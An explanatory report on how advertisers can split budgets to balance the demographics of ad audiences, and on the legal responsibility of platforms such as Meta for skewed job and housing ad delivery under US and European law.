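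*Facebook Recruitment Using Zip Codes to Improve Diversity in Health Research* describes a study that recruited people who wanted to stop smoking. The researchers tested a lookalike audience built from people who had filled in the study's enquiry form. An enquiry cost 3.98 dollars, not significantly less than the 4.27 dollars in the ordinary campaign. The paper does not report who saw the adverts. The researchers soon stopped the test because they could not tell participants how Facebook would use their data, or ask for consent from friends whose data it might also use.

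Most of the evidence on balancing outreach therefore comes from sponsors who divided their budgets.

### How a budget split works

A budget split replaces one campaign with several, each with its own budget and demographic group. Suppose the college has 1,000 dollars to advertise its programming course:

1. The college decides what to balance and against what target. Here it wants women and men to receive equal numbers of impressions.
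2. It makes two copies of its campaign, one for women only and one for men only. The platform can no longer spend the women's money on men.
3. It divides the budget. With no earlier results to guide it, the college starts with equal amounts.
4. After a few days, it calculates what each group costs and divides the remaining money again.

For the last step, the college can use this formula:

budget share(g) = target share(g) × cost(g) ÷ [sum of target share(h) × cost(h) over every group h]

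In the earlier example, a thousand impressions cost 10 dollars for women and 8 dollars for men. To reach both groups equally, the advertiser therefore needs to spend 10/18 of the budget, or 556 dollars, on the campaign for women and 444 dollars on the campaign for men. Each campaign then buys about 55,600 impressions.

The college would have to split its budget differently to balance clicks instead of impressions. In the same example, a click from a woman cost 1 dollar and a click from a man cost 2 dollars, so the college would spend 333 dollars on showing the ad to women and 667 dollars on showing it to men. Women would account for a third of the spending, whereas balancing impressions would require spending more than half on them.

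Like a quota, a split does not control which women and which men the platform chooses.

### Adding a campaign for the missing group

A sponsor can also keep its original campaign and add another for the group it is missing. Ali, Foreman and colleagues (2020) did this when recruiting Americans for a COVID-19 survey, as they describe in *Social media as a recruitment platform for a nationwide online survey*. Their first advert was open to everyone, but men's share of the respondents fell over the first six days. Over the whole campaign, 4.9% of the women who saw the adverts clicked, compared with 3.5% of the men. The researchers suspected that Facebook had favoured women because their clicks were cheaper.

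They added an advert for men only and gave it 95% of the budget for two days. Men's share of all respondents rose from about 20% to 40%. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the starting share as 27%.) The whole campaign cost 906 dollars, so the correction was affordable. But it did little for racial balance, as 92% of the people who completed the survey were non-Hispanic white. An advert for minority groups ran only on the last day, too late to show whether it worked.

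Another survey, *Using Facebook Advertising to Recruit Representative Samples*, had a larger imbalance. Men made up 12% of the people recruited through its general and rural adverts, and 92% of those recruited through an advert for men. Including the advert for men raised their overall share to 26% (236 of 898 recruits), but that advert would have needed a much larger budget to balance the sample. Each person it recruited cost 3.04 Canadian dollars in advertising, compared with 1.24 for the other adverts.

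### Finding the right people

A separate budget helps only if the campaign reaches the group it is for. Gelauff and colleagues tested this by asking people to complete a demographic survey after they had voted. A code in each advert's link identified the campaign each person had come from.

| City | How the campaign selected people | Group | Group's share of population | Group's share of votes from the campaign |
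|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durham | Facebook's estimate of cultural interests | African Americans | 37% | 21% |
| Durham | Voter list | African Americans | 37% | 69% |
| Greensboro | Voter list | African Americans | 41% | 70% |
| Greensboro | Voter list | Aged 18–44 | 55% | 100% |
| Greensboro | Voter list | Aged 65 and over | 15% | 91% |

If African Americans cast no more than 21% of the votes from any available campaign, no division of the budget can raise their overall share to 37%. Adding the voter-list campaign makes 37% possible. If the city got a third of its votes from a campaign where African Americans cast 69% of the votes, and the rest from one where they cast 21%, they would cast 37% of the total.

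African Americans cast a larger share of the votes produced by the campaign based on Facebook's estimates than of those produced by the general campaign, but the general campaign produced more African American votes per dollar. Moving money from the general campaign to the targeted one would therefore have raised the African American share of votes while reducing the number of African Americans who voted. A sponsor that looked only at percentages would have missed this form of levelling down.

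Voter lists avoid this problem but omit people who have not registered. In Greensboro, the researchers ran an additional campaign for everyone in the city who was not in another campaign's audience. This gave more residents a chance to see the advert but gave the researchers less control over the demographic mix.

### Balancing responses with only a few campaigns

The cities wanted balance among the people who voted as well as among those who saw the adverts. In Greensboro, votes per dollar differed by more than a factor of six between the campaign for African American voters and the one for other voters, so equal spending would have produced very unequal turnout.

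A city could run a separate campaign for every combination of race, age and gender, but small campaigns can be expensive. Gelauff and colleagues tested this by randomly dividing their list of African American voters in Greensboro into four parts. Each part got 25 dollars a day, instead of about 100 dollars for the whole list. The average cost per click rose and became less predictable. When the researchers went back to the full list, the cost returned to about its original level, so the increase did not come from people growing tired of the advert.

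They therefore designed an algorithm that divides many groups among a few campaigns. It assumes that the platform splits each campaign's money between groups in fixed proportions, such as by the number of people in each. The number of responses from a group is then:

responses = campaign budget × group's share of that budget × group's responses per dollar

Suppose the college wants equal numbers of responses from four groups of the same size. A response costs 2 dollars from younger women, 3 from younger men, 8 from older women and 10 from older men. These are the results if each campaign spends just enough to get 100 responses from its most expensive group:

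| Campaigns | Younger women | Younger men | Older women | Older men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for everyone | 47% | 31% | 12% | 9% |
| Younger women with older men; younger men with older women | 52% | 28% | 10% | 10% |
| Younger people; older people | 32% | 21% | 26% | 21% |
| Four separate campaigns | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Using two campaigns comes close to an even split if each contains groups with similar costs. It helps little if each combines a cheap group with an expensive one, because the spending needed to reach the expensive group also produces many extra responses from the cheap one.

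The algorithm applies this idea to groups of different sizes. It calculates how intensively the city must advertise to each group to get a fair share of the responses, and sorts the groups by that figure. It then uses dynamic programming, which solves smaller versions of a problem and combines their solutions, to choose where to divide the sorted list into campaigns and which groups to leave out if it cannot achieve a fair share for all of them. The researchers proved that the result is the best possible for this objective under their assumptions.

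They simulated the algorithm with data from Greensboro, using 12 combinations of race, age and gender. A group counted as satisfied if its share of the votes was at least a chosen percentage of its fair share, which here means its share of the population:

| Minimum, as a percentage of fair share | Two campaigns: groups satisfied | Cost per vote | Four campaigns: groups satisfied | Cost per vote |
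|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 23.73 dollars | 12 | 22.47 dollars |
| 70% | 10 | 32.07 dollars | 12 | 25.09 dollars |
| 100% | 9 | 43.67 dollars | 11 | 34.02 dollars |

In simulation, four campaigns were enough to bring every group to at least 70% of its fair share. But the researchers never ran these campaigns, and the simulation's assumption about how platforms divide money is only approximate. In their real adverts, a group's share of spending ranged from 0.4 to 1.6 times its share of the voter list, so a live campaign could be much less balanced than the simulation.

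### Spanish speakers and food benefits

GetCalFresh, a service from the non-profit Code for America, helps Californians apply for food benefits, formerly known as food stamps. It advertises on Google to people who search for phrases such as "apply for food stamps". In San Diego County, Spanish speakers submitted only about 7% of the applications that came through these adverts, although Spanish was the main language of 23% of adults below the poverty line. *Popular Support for Balancing Equity and Efficiency in Resource Allocation* (Koenecke, Giannella and colleagues, 2023) investigated how much closing this gap would cost.

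The researchers ran separate English and Spanish campaigns in September and October 2020. The campaigns alternated in four-hour blocks so that they would not bid against each other for searches such as "SNAP", the programme's name in both languages. When Google's software bid to maximise applications, each application cost 3.8 times as much through the Spanish campaign as through the English one. When the researchers set a target cost per application, it cost 1.4 times as much, so the cost of balancing applications between the two languages depended heavily on the bidding method.

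The researchers could not establish why the Spanish campaign cost more. Fewer people may have searched in Spanish, or Google may have misjudged the quality of Spanish adverts. The 7% figure also counts applications, so it does not by itself show whether Spanish speakers saw fewer adverts or were less likely to apply after seeing one.

Each campaign also brought in some speakers of the other language, perhaps because people were bilingual or shared a computer. The table shows the expected daily applications for about $400 under the more expensive bidding method. The 42% row follows from the researchers' figures and, like the 20% row, assumes that results change linearly as money moves between the campaigns.

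| Budget for Spanish campaign | English speakers | Spanish speakers | Total | Spanish speakers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36 | 3 | 39 | 8% |
| 20% | 30 | 5 | 35 | 14% |
| 42% | 24 | 7 | 31 | 23% |
| 100% | 7 | 13 | 20 | 65% |

Matching the 23% target would add about four Spanish speakers a day and lose about twelve English speakers, all of whom might need help buying food. Koenecke and colleagues asked 1,532 Americans to choose between options like these. Only about 27% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans preferred the option with the most applications overall. But when the choice was between helping one Spanish speaker and helping three or six English speakers, most people chose the English speakers. The survey was in English and did not specifically seek out people who received food benefits, so it is a weak guide to what those most affected would want.

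GetCalFresh later changed its budgets to bring in more Spanish speakers, roughly in line with their share of people in poverty.

### Separate budgets compared with VRS

Adverts with VRS reached fewer people than the same adverts without it. In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues tested whether splitting the budget could do better. They budgeted 5 dollars for each of four campaigns, aimed at Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared the combined results with those of one 20-dollar campaign under VRS. They made 36 comparisons, using the six adverts from their other tests.

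In the vast majority of comparisons, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men than VRS did. The total budget was the same, so each person cost less to reach. Balancing an audience therefore need not cost as much as it does with VRS. Levelling down is also less of a concern for this kind of split, because every group usually gained.

The comparison does not show that a split costs less than an ordinary campaign, or that it always balances an audience. The researchers caution that equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions. They also knew each person's race and gender from voter records, which most advertisers do not have.

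### A state agency's Google campaigns

Corpus and Koenecke tested a split on the state government's Google adverts for people starting businesses. Women owned fewer businesses than men in the state, and the agency wanted equal numbers of impressions for women and men so that its adverts would not widen the gap.

The agency had two Google Search campaigns with the same adverts, keywords and average daily budget of 65 dollars. Google's software optimised one for the number of clicks and the other for the number of conversions, meaning further clicks on useful links within the website. The researchers examined 31 weeks of results from April to November 2024, then ran a budget split for six weeks in January and February 2025.

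Google does not let advertisers target users of unknown gender separately. The researchers wanted to include them, so they alternated between two pairs of campaigns:

| Cycle | First campaign | Second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| A | Women | Men and unknown users |
| B | Men | Women and unknown users |

The researchers split the budget equally between campaigns for women and campaigns for men, whether or not these included users of unknown gender. Alternating the cycles at different times and days prevented the campaigns from competing for the same people and let the researchers compare the single-gender campaigns with those that included users of unknown gender.

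These are men's shares of the impressions, leaving out unknown users:

| Campaign goal | Targeting | Men's share of impressions | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | Everyone (original) | 55.0% | 54.8–55.4% |
| Clicks | Single gender | 52.2% | 51.0–53.4% |
| Clicks | Single gender plus unknown | 54.7% | 53.3–56.1% |
| Conversions | Everyone (original) | 48.6% | 48.0–49.1% |
| Conversions | Single gender | 52.6% | 50.8–54.3% |
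| Conversions | Single gender plus unknown | 49.4% | 47.8–51.1% |

In the clicks campaign, single-gender targeting almost exactly equalised spending, reducing men's share from 56.3% to 49.9%. Men still received 52.2% of the impressions because showing the adverts to women cost more. Even full control over spending therefore removed only a little over half of the skew.

Those figures also show why an advertiser cannot calculate the right budget split just once. In the original campaign, men received 55.0% of the impressions for 56.3% of the money, so an impression shown to a woman cost about 5% less than one shown to a man. Under single-gender targeting, it cost about 10% more. The formula above gives women 49% of the budget at the original prices and 52% at the new ones. Splitting the campaign seems to have changed the prices on which the split depended, although the time of year could also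 have affected them.

The skew also depended on the campaign's goal. Before the budget was split, the clicks campaign favoured men and the conversions campaign slightly favoured women, even though the adverts were the same. This may be because men had a higher click rate in the first campaign and women had a slightly higher conversion rate in the second. Equal budgets then overcorrected the conversions campaign, moving men's share from 1.4 percentage points below half to 2.6 points above.

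Corpus and Koenecke recommend including unknown users as a compromise between balance and cost. The evidence that this reduced the skew is weak, because in both campaigns the interval for the version with unknown users includes the original share, so the small improvements could be chance. The researchers estimate that, at the original clicks campaign's scale, this version would have reached about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 for single-gender targeting. Including unknown users also weakens the advertiser's control because Google decides how much of each budget to spend on them. With this version, 53.2% of spending in the clicks campaign went to men, despite the equal budgets.

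The case for including people whose gender Google does not know is stronger on cost and access. When they were included, impressions cost more than in the original campaigns but less than under single-gender targeting, and the price gap between women and men was smaller. Single-gender targeting also excludes these people, so an agency that used it for a public service could balance delivery between women and men but hide the advert from other people it is supposed to serve.

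The split ran after the original campaigns rather than alongside them, so changes in demand or competition could have caused part of the shift. Six weeks is also a short test, since Google's software needs time to learn how to deliver a new campaign. This problem affects the findings about spending less, because the advertiser set the budgets directly.

Regular adjustment requires regular data, but in this case a private contractor ran the campaigns and owned the results, and the agency could get them only by asking. Corpus and Koenecke recommend that agencies write access to such data into their contracts. They also warn that Google's advertising grants for non-profits limit bids to 2 dollars per click, which could prevent a charity from reaching groups whose clicks cost more, however it divides its budget.

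### What a split can leave unbalanced

When a sponsor splits its outreach into separate campaigns, it balances only the characteristics it splits by. Gelauff and colleagues separated voters by age and race but not by gender. Women made up 58% of the list of voters aged 65 and over but cast 83% of the votes from that campaign. In *Using Facebook Advertising to Recruit Representative Samples*, an advert for people aged 35 to 44 drew recruits from the right age group, but only 2 of the 60 were men.

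Balance can also disappear after people respond. The stop-smoking study ran a campaign in zip codes where many Black households lived and spending on cigarettes was high. The table gives the researchers' estimates for two years of advertising at 20 dollars a day, counting only Black, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people:

| Stage | General campaign: Black people | Zip-code campaign: Black people |
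|---|---|---|
| Enquired | 294 of 2,373 (12%) | 986 of 2,169 (45%) |
| Applied | 56 of 494 (11%) | 115 of 395 (29%) |
| Took part | 9 of 95 (9%) | 11 of 40 (27%) |

In *Facebook Recruitment Using Zip Codes to Improve Diversity in Health Research*, the zip-code campaign more than tripled the number of Black people who enquired but added only about two Black participants, which was not a significant difference. Black people's share of participants rose mainly because far fewer white people took part. A sponsor that wants more people from a group to benefit therefore needs to count how many of them reach the final stage.

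### When advertisers cannot split their budgets

In the US, platforms ban demographic targeting for housing, job and credit ads, which also prevents advertisers from splitting their budgets by demographic group for those ads, as Corpus and Koenecke note. The college could therefore split its budget between women and men when advertising the evening course, but not when advertising its flats or a staff vacancy.

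Even where a split is legal and the platform allows it, the advertiser may not be able to select the right people. Google offers targeting by age, gender, language and household income, but an advertiser concerned about race would need another source of data, such as voter records, which few advertisers have. Personal data bought from brokers can be inaccurate, and buying it may damage trust in a public agency.

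Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta could divide the budget on the advertiser's behalf. Meta already estimates race for VRS and offers tools that move money between campaigns automatically. A landlord could then pay for a balanced audience without being able to choose or see who is in each group.

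## Who is legally responsible for skew that no advertiser chose

Suppose the college advertises a job in its accounts office through Meta. Meta's rules don't let advertisers choose a gender for job adverts, so the college opens the advert to all adults nearby. Of the 10,000 women and 10,000 men who are eligible to see it, Meta shows it to 600 women and 1,000 men.

A woman who never saw the advert could blame the college, which paid for it, or Meta, which chose the recipients. Whether she has a legal claim against either depends on what she must prove and on which organisations the law covers.

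### Intent, impact and indirect discrimination

Intentional discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. The college did not do this, but Meta might have if its delivery model used gender as an input and gave women a lower chance of seeing the advert as a result. If the model used only people's behaviour, a woman suing Meta would need other evidence that it meant to favour men. Proof that Meta knew about the skew would usually not be enough.

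Disparate impact is an American test that does not require intent. In employment and housing cases it has three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice harms one group more than another.
2. The defendant can reply that the practice serves a legitimate need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet the same need.

In a claim over the accounts job advert, the claimant would challenge Meta's delivery optimisation on the ground that 6% of eligible women saw the advert, compared with 10% of eligible men. Meta could reply that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to respond. The claimant could point to the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which Meta built to reduce such gaps in housing adverts, and Meta could answer that VRS raises costs.

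The first step can be difficult for an outsider. A claimant must identify the practice that caused the disparity and cannot rely on the disparity alone, according to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss*, a 2025 ruling in a case about Meta's college adverts. A paired-ad test can help by tracing a skew to delivery.

European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice has developed both concepts by answering questions from national courts, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025). *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that a 2006 EU directive bans sex discrimination in employment, and that member states must write it into national law but can adopt stricter rules.

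Direct discrimination is treating someone less favourably on the ground of sex, whatever the motive. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

Lütz's (2026) lecture for lawyers, *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, gives examples of direct and indirect discrimination. A company that wants to hire only male developers discriminates directly. A company that accepts only developers at least 1.75 metres tall may discriminate indirectly, because fewer women are that tall. A company may also discriminate indirectly if its AI system gives job applicants a lower "talent score" for having worked part-time or taken family leave. Ad delivery can work similarly, because a person's past behaviour can lower their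 chance of seeing a job advert.

Under the European test, a claimant also has less to prove at first. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it did not discriminate. This helps her when only the company can inspect the algorithm.

### Is a balanced audience a defence?

The college could show that its eligible audience was half women. How much this would help depends on the test and on who is defending the case:

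| Test | For the college | For Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional discrimination | Good evidence that it did not try to exclude women | Little help, because Meta chose the recipients later |
| Disparate impact | Suggests that its targeting did not cause the disparity | Makes delivery the more likely cause |
| Indirect discrimination | Suggests that its targeting did not disadvantage women | Neither disproves the disadvantage nor justifies it |

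The same evidence can therefore help the advertiser and hurt the platform. If the eligible audience had been 70% men, Meta could have blamed the college's targeting for much of the skew.

The college could still be liable. A claimant could challenge its own choices, such as recruiting through only one platform or optimising its ads for clicks. She could also argue that it saw Meta's reports of a mostly male audience and did nothing. These arguments seem weaker than a claim about delivery, because the college cannot control the auction. However, balanced targeting would not rebut them.

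*Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 US Supreme Court case, concerned another two-stage selection. Connecticut required employees who wanted to become supervisors to pass a written test. About 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed. The state then promoted 23% of all Black candidates and 14% of all white candidates. The court held that this final result did not excuse the test, because the law protected each person who had lost a chance at the first stage.

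If a balanced final outcome does not excuse a skewed first stage, a balanced eligible audience is unlikely to excuse skewed delivery. The case also suggests that an employer would take a legal risk by deliberately making its eligible audience mostly women to offset skewed delivery.

### The Global Witness tests

In 2021 the British campaign group Global Witness advertised jobs on Facebook in the UK. Men made up 96% of the people who saw an advert for mechanics, and women made up 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses, according to Arab News' *Facebook slammed over sexist job advertising* (2021). Global Witness complained about the skew to the UK's equality and data protection regulators. Its barrister, Schona Jolly, wrote that the facts gave rise to "a strong suspicion" that Facebook had broken the Equality Act 2010. According to Global Witness, Facebook replied that its system tries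 to show people the adverts "they will be most interested in".

Global Witness then ran real job adverts in France, India, Ireland, the Netherlands, South Africa and the UK. It targeted all adults who lived in each country or had recently been there, and used an objective that asked Facebook to find people likely to click, according to Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook’s sexist algorithm* (2023). Ekklesia, a British think tank, published some of the results:

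| Where the adverts ran | Job | Who saw them |
|---|---|---|
| All six countries | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| All six countries | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |

The adverts had the same targeting, so the difference in who saw them probably arose during delivery. But Global Witness did not pair jobs with similar qualifications, as Imana and colleagues had in 2021, so Facebook might have been showing each advert to people who already worked in that field. The tests are therefore good evidence of a disparity but weaker evidence that it was unjustified. Under European law, Meta would have to justify the disparity.

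Meta told Global Witness that it restricted the targeting of job, housing and credit adverts and did "not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender". This did not address the complaint, which was about how the adverts were delivered after targeting.

### The Dutch decision

Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, took the evidence to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which assesses complaints under the country's equal treatment laws. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job adverts to Dutch users.

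Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary from the complainants' law firm, sets out the reasoning:

1. Offering job adverts on Facebook is a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta must not discriminate by gender when it provides that service.
2. The Global Witness research was enough to create a presumption of indirect discrimination.
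3. Meta did not rebut the presumption.
4. Meta has a duty of care to monitor how far its algorithm promotes stereotypes and to counteract them, and it had not shown that it did so.

The first step makes the platform responsible for its own conduct, so the Institute did not have to find that an employer had discriminated and that Meta had helped.

According to the ruling, as quoted by Dotto in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta acknowledged that "the gender data point can be part of the algorithm". It did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta’s policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* points out that the algorithm also learns from clicks, so a biased profile of a user can develop over time.

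If a model uses gender to decide who sees a job ad, a lawyer could argue that this is direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify. The Institute found indirect discrimination instead, so its reasoning could also apply to a model that never receives anyone's gender. Removing gender from the inputs might therefore fail to satisfy the duty of care if the audience remained skewed.

Meta argued throughout the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, according to *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an October 2026 report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı. In an interview in the report, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at Bureau Clara Wichmann, said that platforms justify such profiling by saying that advertisers want to reach people who are likely to click, but that a likely click does not show that someone is qualified for the job. The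 complainants won only in part, because the Institute found no age discrimination, although Global Witness had found that some age groups saw the adverts more than others.

Dotto reports that the ruling is not legally binding, but that a court would have to consider it if the case went further. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer Dotto interviewed, said the ruling could lead to fines from the data protection regulator or orders to change the algorithm. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public report of a fine, a court judgment or a change to the algorithm.

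### A similar ruling in France

On 10 October 2025, France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found that Meta's system treated Facebook users differently because of their gender and that this was indirect discrimination. The decision followed a complaint from Global Witness and French women's organisations. The watchdog recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make job adverts non-discriminatory, and gave Meta three months to report what it had done.

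Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. The deadline passed in early 2026, and Meta does not appear to have announced any changes in response.

Two national bodies have applied the concept of indirect discrimination to ad delivery, and both found Meta responsible. But both relied on tests from the same campaign group, and neither could force Meta to change its system.

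### Federal enforcement in the United States

In 2019, shortly after Facebook settled with the National Fair Housing Alliance and others over targeting, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged the company with housing discrimination. HUD alleged that Facebook's delivery algorithms excluded people from the audience for housing adverts even when the advertiser had not asked for this, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook’s ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs* (2021).

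A charge is a formal accusation that follows an investigation. HUD opened this case without a complaint from the public and later referred it to the U.S. Department of Justice, which led to the 2022 settlement that created VRS. Because Meta settled, no court decided whether its delivery of housing adverts was unlawful.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on employment discrimination, applies to employers, unions and employment agencies, so a Title VII claim against Meta over job adverts depends partly on whether Meta counts as one of these. In a charge to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), Real Women in Trucking, an organisation of women truck drivers, accused Meta of breaking Title VII and the federal law on age discrimination. The charge used Meta's own data on the audiences of many job adverts, according to Gupta Wessler, a law firm that represents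 the group.

Federal policy has since turned against disparate-impact claims. In an April 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to give them low priority. That September, the EEOC decided to close workers' complaints that relied on disparate impact, and in January 2026 HUD proposed deleting its disparate-impact regulations.

Private claimants can still bring disparate-impact claims, because an executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted it under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. But under this policy the federal government is unlikely to bring a new case about skew without evidence of intent. Private claimants usually have less money than the government and no power to inspect Meta's systems before they sue.

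### Equal Rights Center v. Meta

On 11 February 2025, the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, D.C., sued Meta in a local court. *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) alleges that Meta disproportionately steers adverts for for-profit colleges to Black people and adverts for public colleges to white people. Imana and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 2024 audit.

Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* notes that the case is one of the few to concern only ad delivery. It presents the case's use of local civil rights and consumer protection law as a model for others while the federal government is "abandoning civil rights protections".

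The Equal Rights Center claims that Meta denies Black users full and equal enjoyment of a service, namely personalised adverts. Washington's human rights law covers any business that provides services to people in the city, so the centre does not need to show that Meta is a college or an employment agency. The centre also claims that Meta misled users by saying it chose adverts for their relevance and value without disclosing that it delivered them partly by race. Under the city's consumer law, the centre does not have to prove that Meta intended to mislead anyone or that anyone believed the statement.

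Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the centre was trying to "shoehorn" ad delivery into a general ban on discrimination, when the city had a specific rule about discriminatory adverts. It also said the centre had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact, and had made "zero factual allegations" about how many Black users in Washington had received such adverts.

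Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of Meta's arguments on 24 July 2025. The specific rule covers adverts indicating that a business will refuse some people, and the centre had not complained about the adverts' content. On disparate impact, she found that the centre had identified a practice, Meta's delivery algorithm, and connected it to a disparity.

At this stage, the judge had to assume that the centre's factual allegations were true. The centre must still prove them, and Meta's point about local figures may matter more then, because the 2024 audit did not measure who saw college adverts in Washington. Meta had to file its answer by 14 August 2025. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* listed the case as ongoing that September, and no court appears to have publicly ruled since on whether Meta discriminated.

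### Does Section 230 protect delivery?

Meta's broadest defence was Section 230, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why people usually cannot sue Facebook over a user's defamatory post. Meta argued that the colleges had written the adverts and that the lawsuit treated Meta as the adverts' publisher.

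The D.C. Superior Court rejected Meta's claim to immunity because the alleged harm came from the steering, which Meta did itself. An advert for a for-profit college can be lawful and still be delivered in a discriminatory way. Following an earlier local ruling, the judge also held that Meta was not immune merely because there would be nothing to steer without the colleges' adverts.

Meta's position has some merit, because deciding who sees what is a large part of publishing. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York held that Section 230 applied even when Facebook used algorithms to match users with other people's content. The content also matters in the college case, because steering users towards one kind of college would do little harm if both kinds offered the same prospects.

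However, Section 230 protects a service from responsibility for other people's information, and no college told Meta to prefer Black or white recipients. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another federal appeals court held that a platform's algorithmic recommendations could be its own speech, which Section 230 does not cover. The Washington ruling comes from a trial court and does not bind courts elsewhere, so the dispute remains open.

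Neutral targeting makes the platform's position harder to defend. If a landlord had told Facebook to exclude women, Facebook could say that it was following the landlord's instruction. It cannot say that about skew in the delivery of an ad that the landlord aimed at everyone.

### The EU AI Act and job adverts

Discrimination law usually applies after someone has been harmed. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 (Council of Europe, *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination*), adds duties that apply before and during a system's use. Its list of high-risk systems includes AI intended for recruitment, in particular "to place targeted job advertisements". This entry does not cover the college's adverts for courses or flats.

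Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must manage risks to fundamental rights throughout the system's life, examine its data for bias, keep records and allow for human oversight. Balanced training data would help with the duty to examine data for bias but would not fulfil the duty to manage risks, because a system can create new risks once it is running. The Act does not require job adverts to reach equal numbers of women and men.

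The EU's AI Act could make discrimination easier to prove. Lütz explains that equality bodies will be able to request documents about high-risk systems and, in some cases, have the systems tested. Providers may also process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, if strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A body like the Dutch Institute could then examine a delivery model directly instead of relying on adverts that campaigners had bought.

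Meta's delivery system is arguably "intended" for recruitment, because Meta asks employers to declare their job adverts and applies special rules to them, and so knowingly offers the system for this purpose. Meta might reply that the same system also places adverts for running shoes. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but the exemption does not cover ad delivery, because ad delivery profiles people.

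These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 26 March 2026, the European Parliament voted to postpone them to 2 December 2027, according to Lütz. The vote set the Parliament's negotiating position, so the later date depended on agreement with the Council, which represents national governments. The wider reform would also reduce the powers of equality bodies under the Act. Existing discrimination law applies regardless of when these duties take effect.

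### When the platform changes the advert

Responsibility is less clear when the platform also changes the advert. In October 2026, the online bookseller Bookshop.org complained that Meta's AI had added an illustration to one of its adverts without the bookseller's knowledge. An account update had switched the feature on.

The trade magazine Adweek read Meta's new terms as making advertisers "solely responsible", from 30 October 2026, for whatever Meta's AI creates or changes in their adverts, even if Meta switched the feature on (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk*). Under the earlier wording that Adweek quoted, advertisers were responsible only if they had chosen to use the AI tools. Rijo could not check the quoted passages against Meta's own text.

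Such a change could affect who sees a job advert. Suppose the college advertises its accounts job with a photograph of the building, and Meta's AI replaces it with a picture of a man at a desk. Pictures strongly affected delivery in the 2019 experiments by Ali and colleagues, so the new picture could skew the audience towards men. Meta would have chosen the picture and the recipients, but its terms would make the college responsible for the picture.

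A contract can determine which of the two companies pays, but it cannot take away the rights of a woman who never agreed to it. She could still bring a claim against Meta if the law covered its conduct. Meta's defence might also be weaker under Section 230, which does not protect a service from liability for content it helped to create.

Audience expansion raises a similar problem. If the college supplies a balanced list and Meta adds people who are mostly men, Meta has influenced both who is eligible to see the advert and who sees it. The college could be partly responsible if it knew about the expansion and could have switched it off. If Meta doesn't let the college switch it off, the resulting audience is harder to describe as the college's choice.

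The contract could still leave the college with most of the bill. According to Rijo, advertisers already agree to cover Meta's losses from third-party claims, while Meta limits its own liability to the greater of 100 dollars or the fees the advertiser paid in the previous twelve months. If the college had spent 1,000 dollars on adverts in those twelve months, it could recover at most 1,000 dollars from Meta under those terms, even if defending a lawsuit over Meta's picture cost far more.
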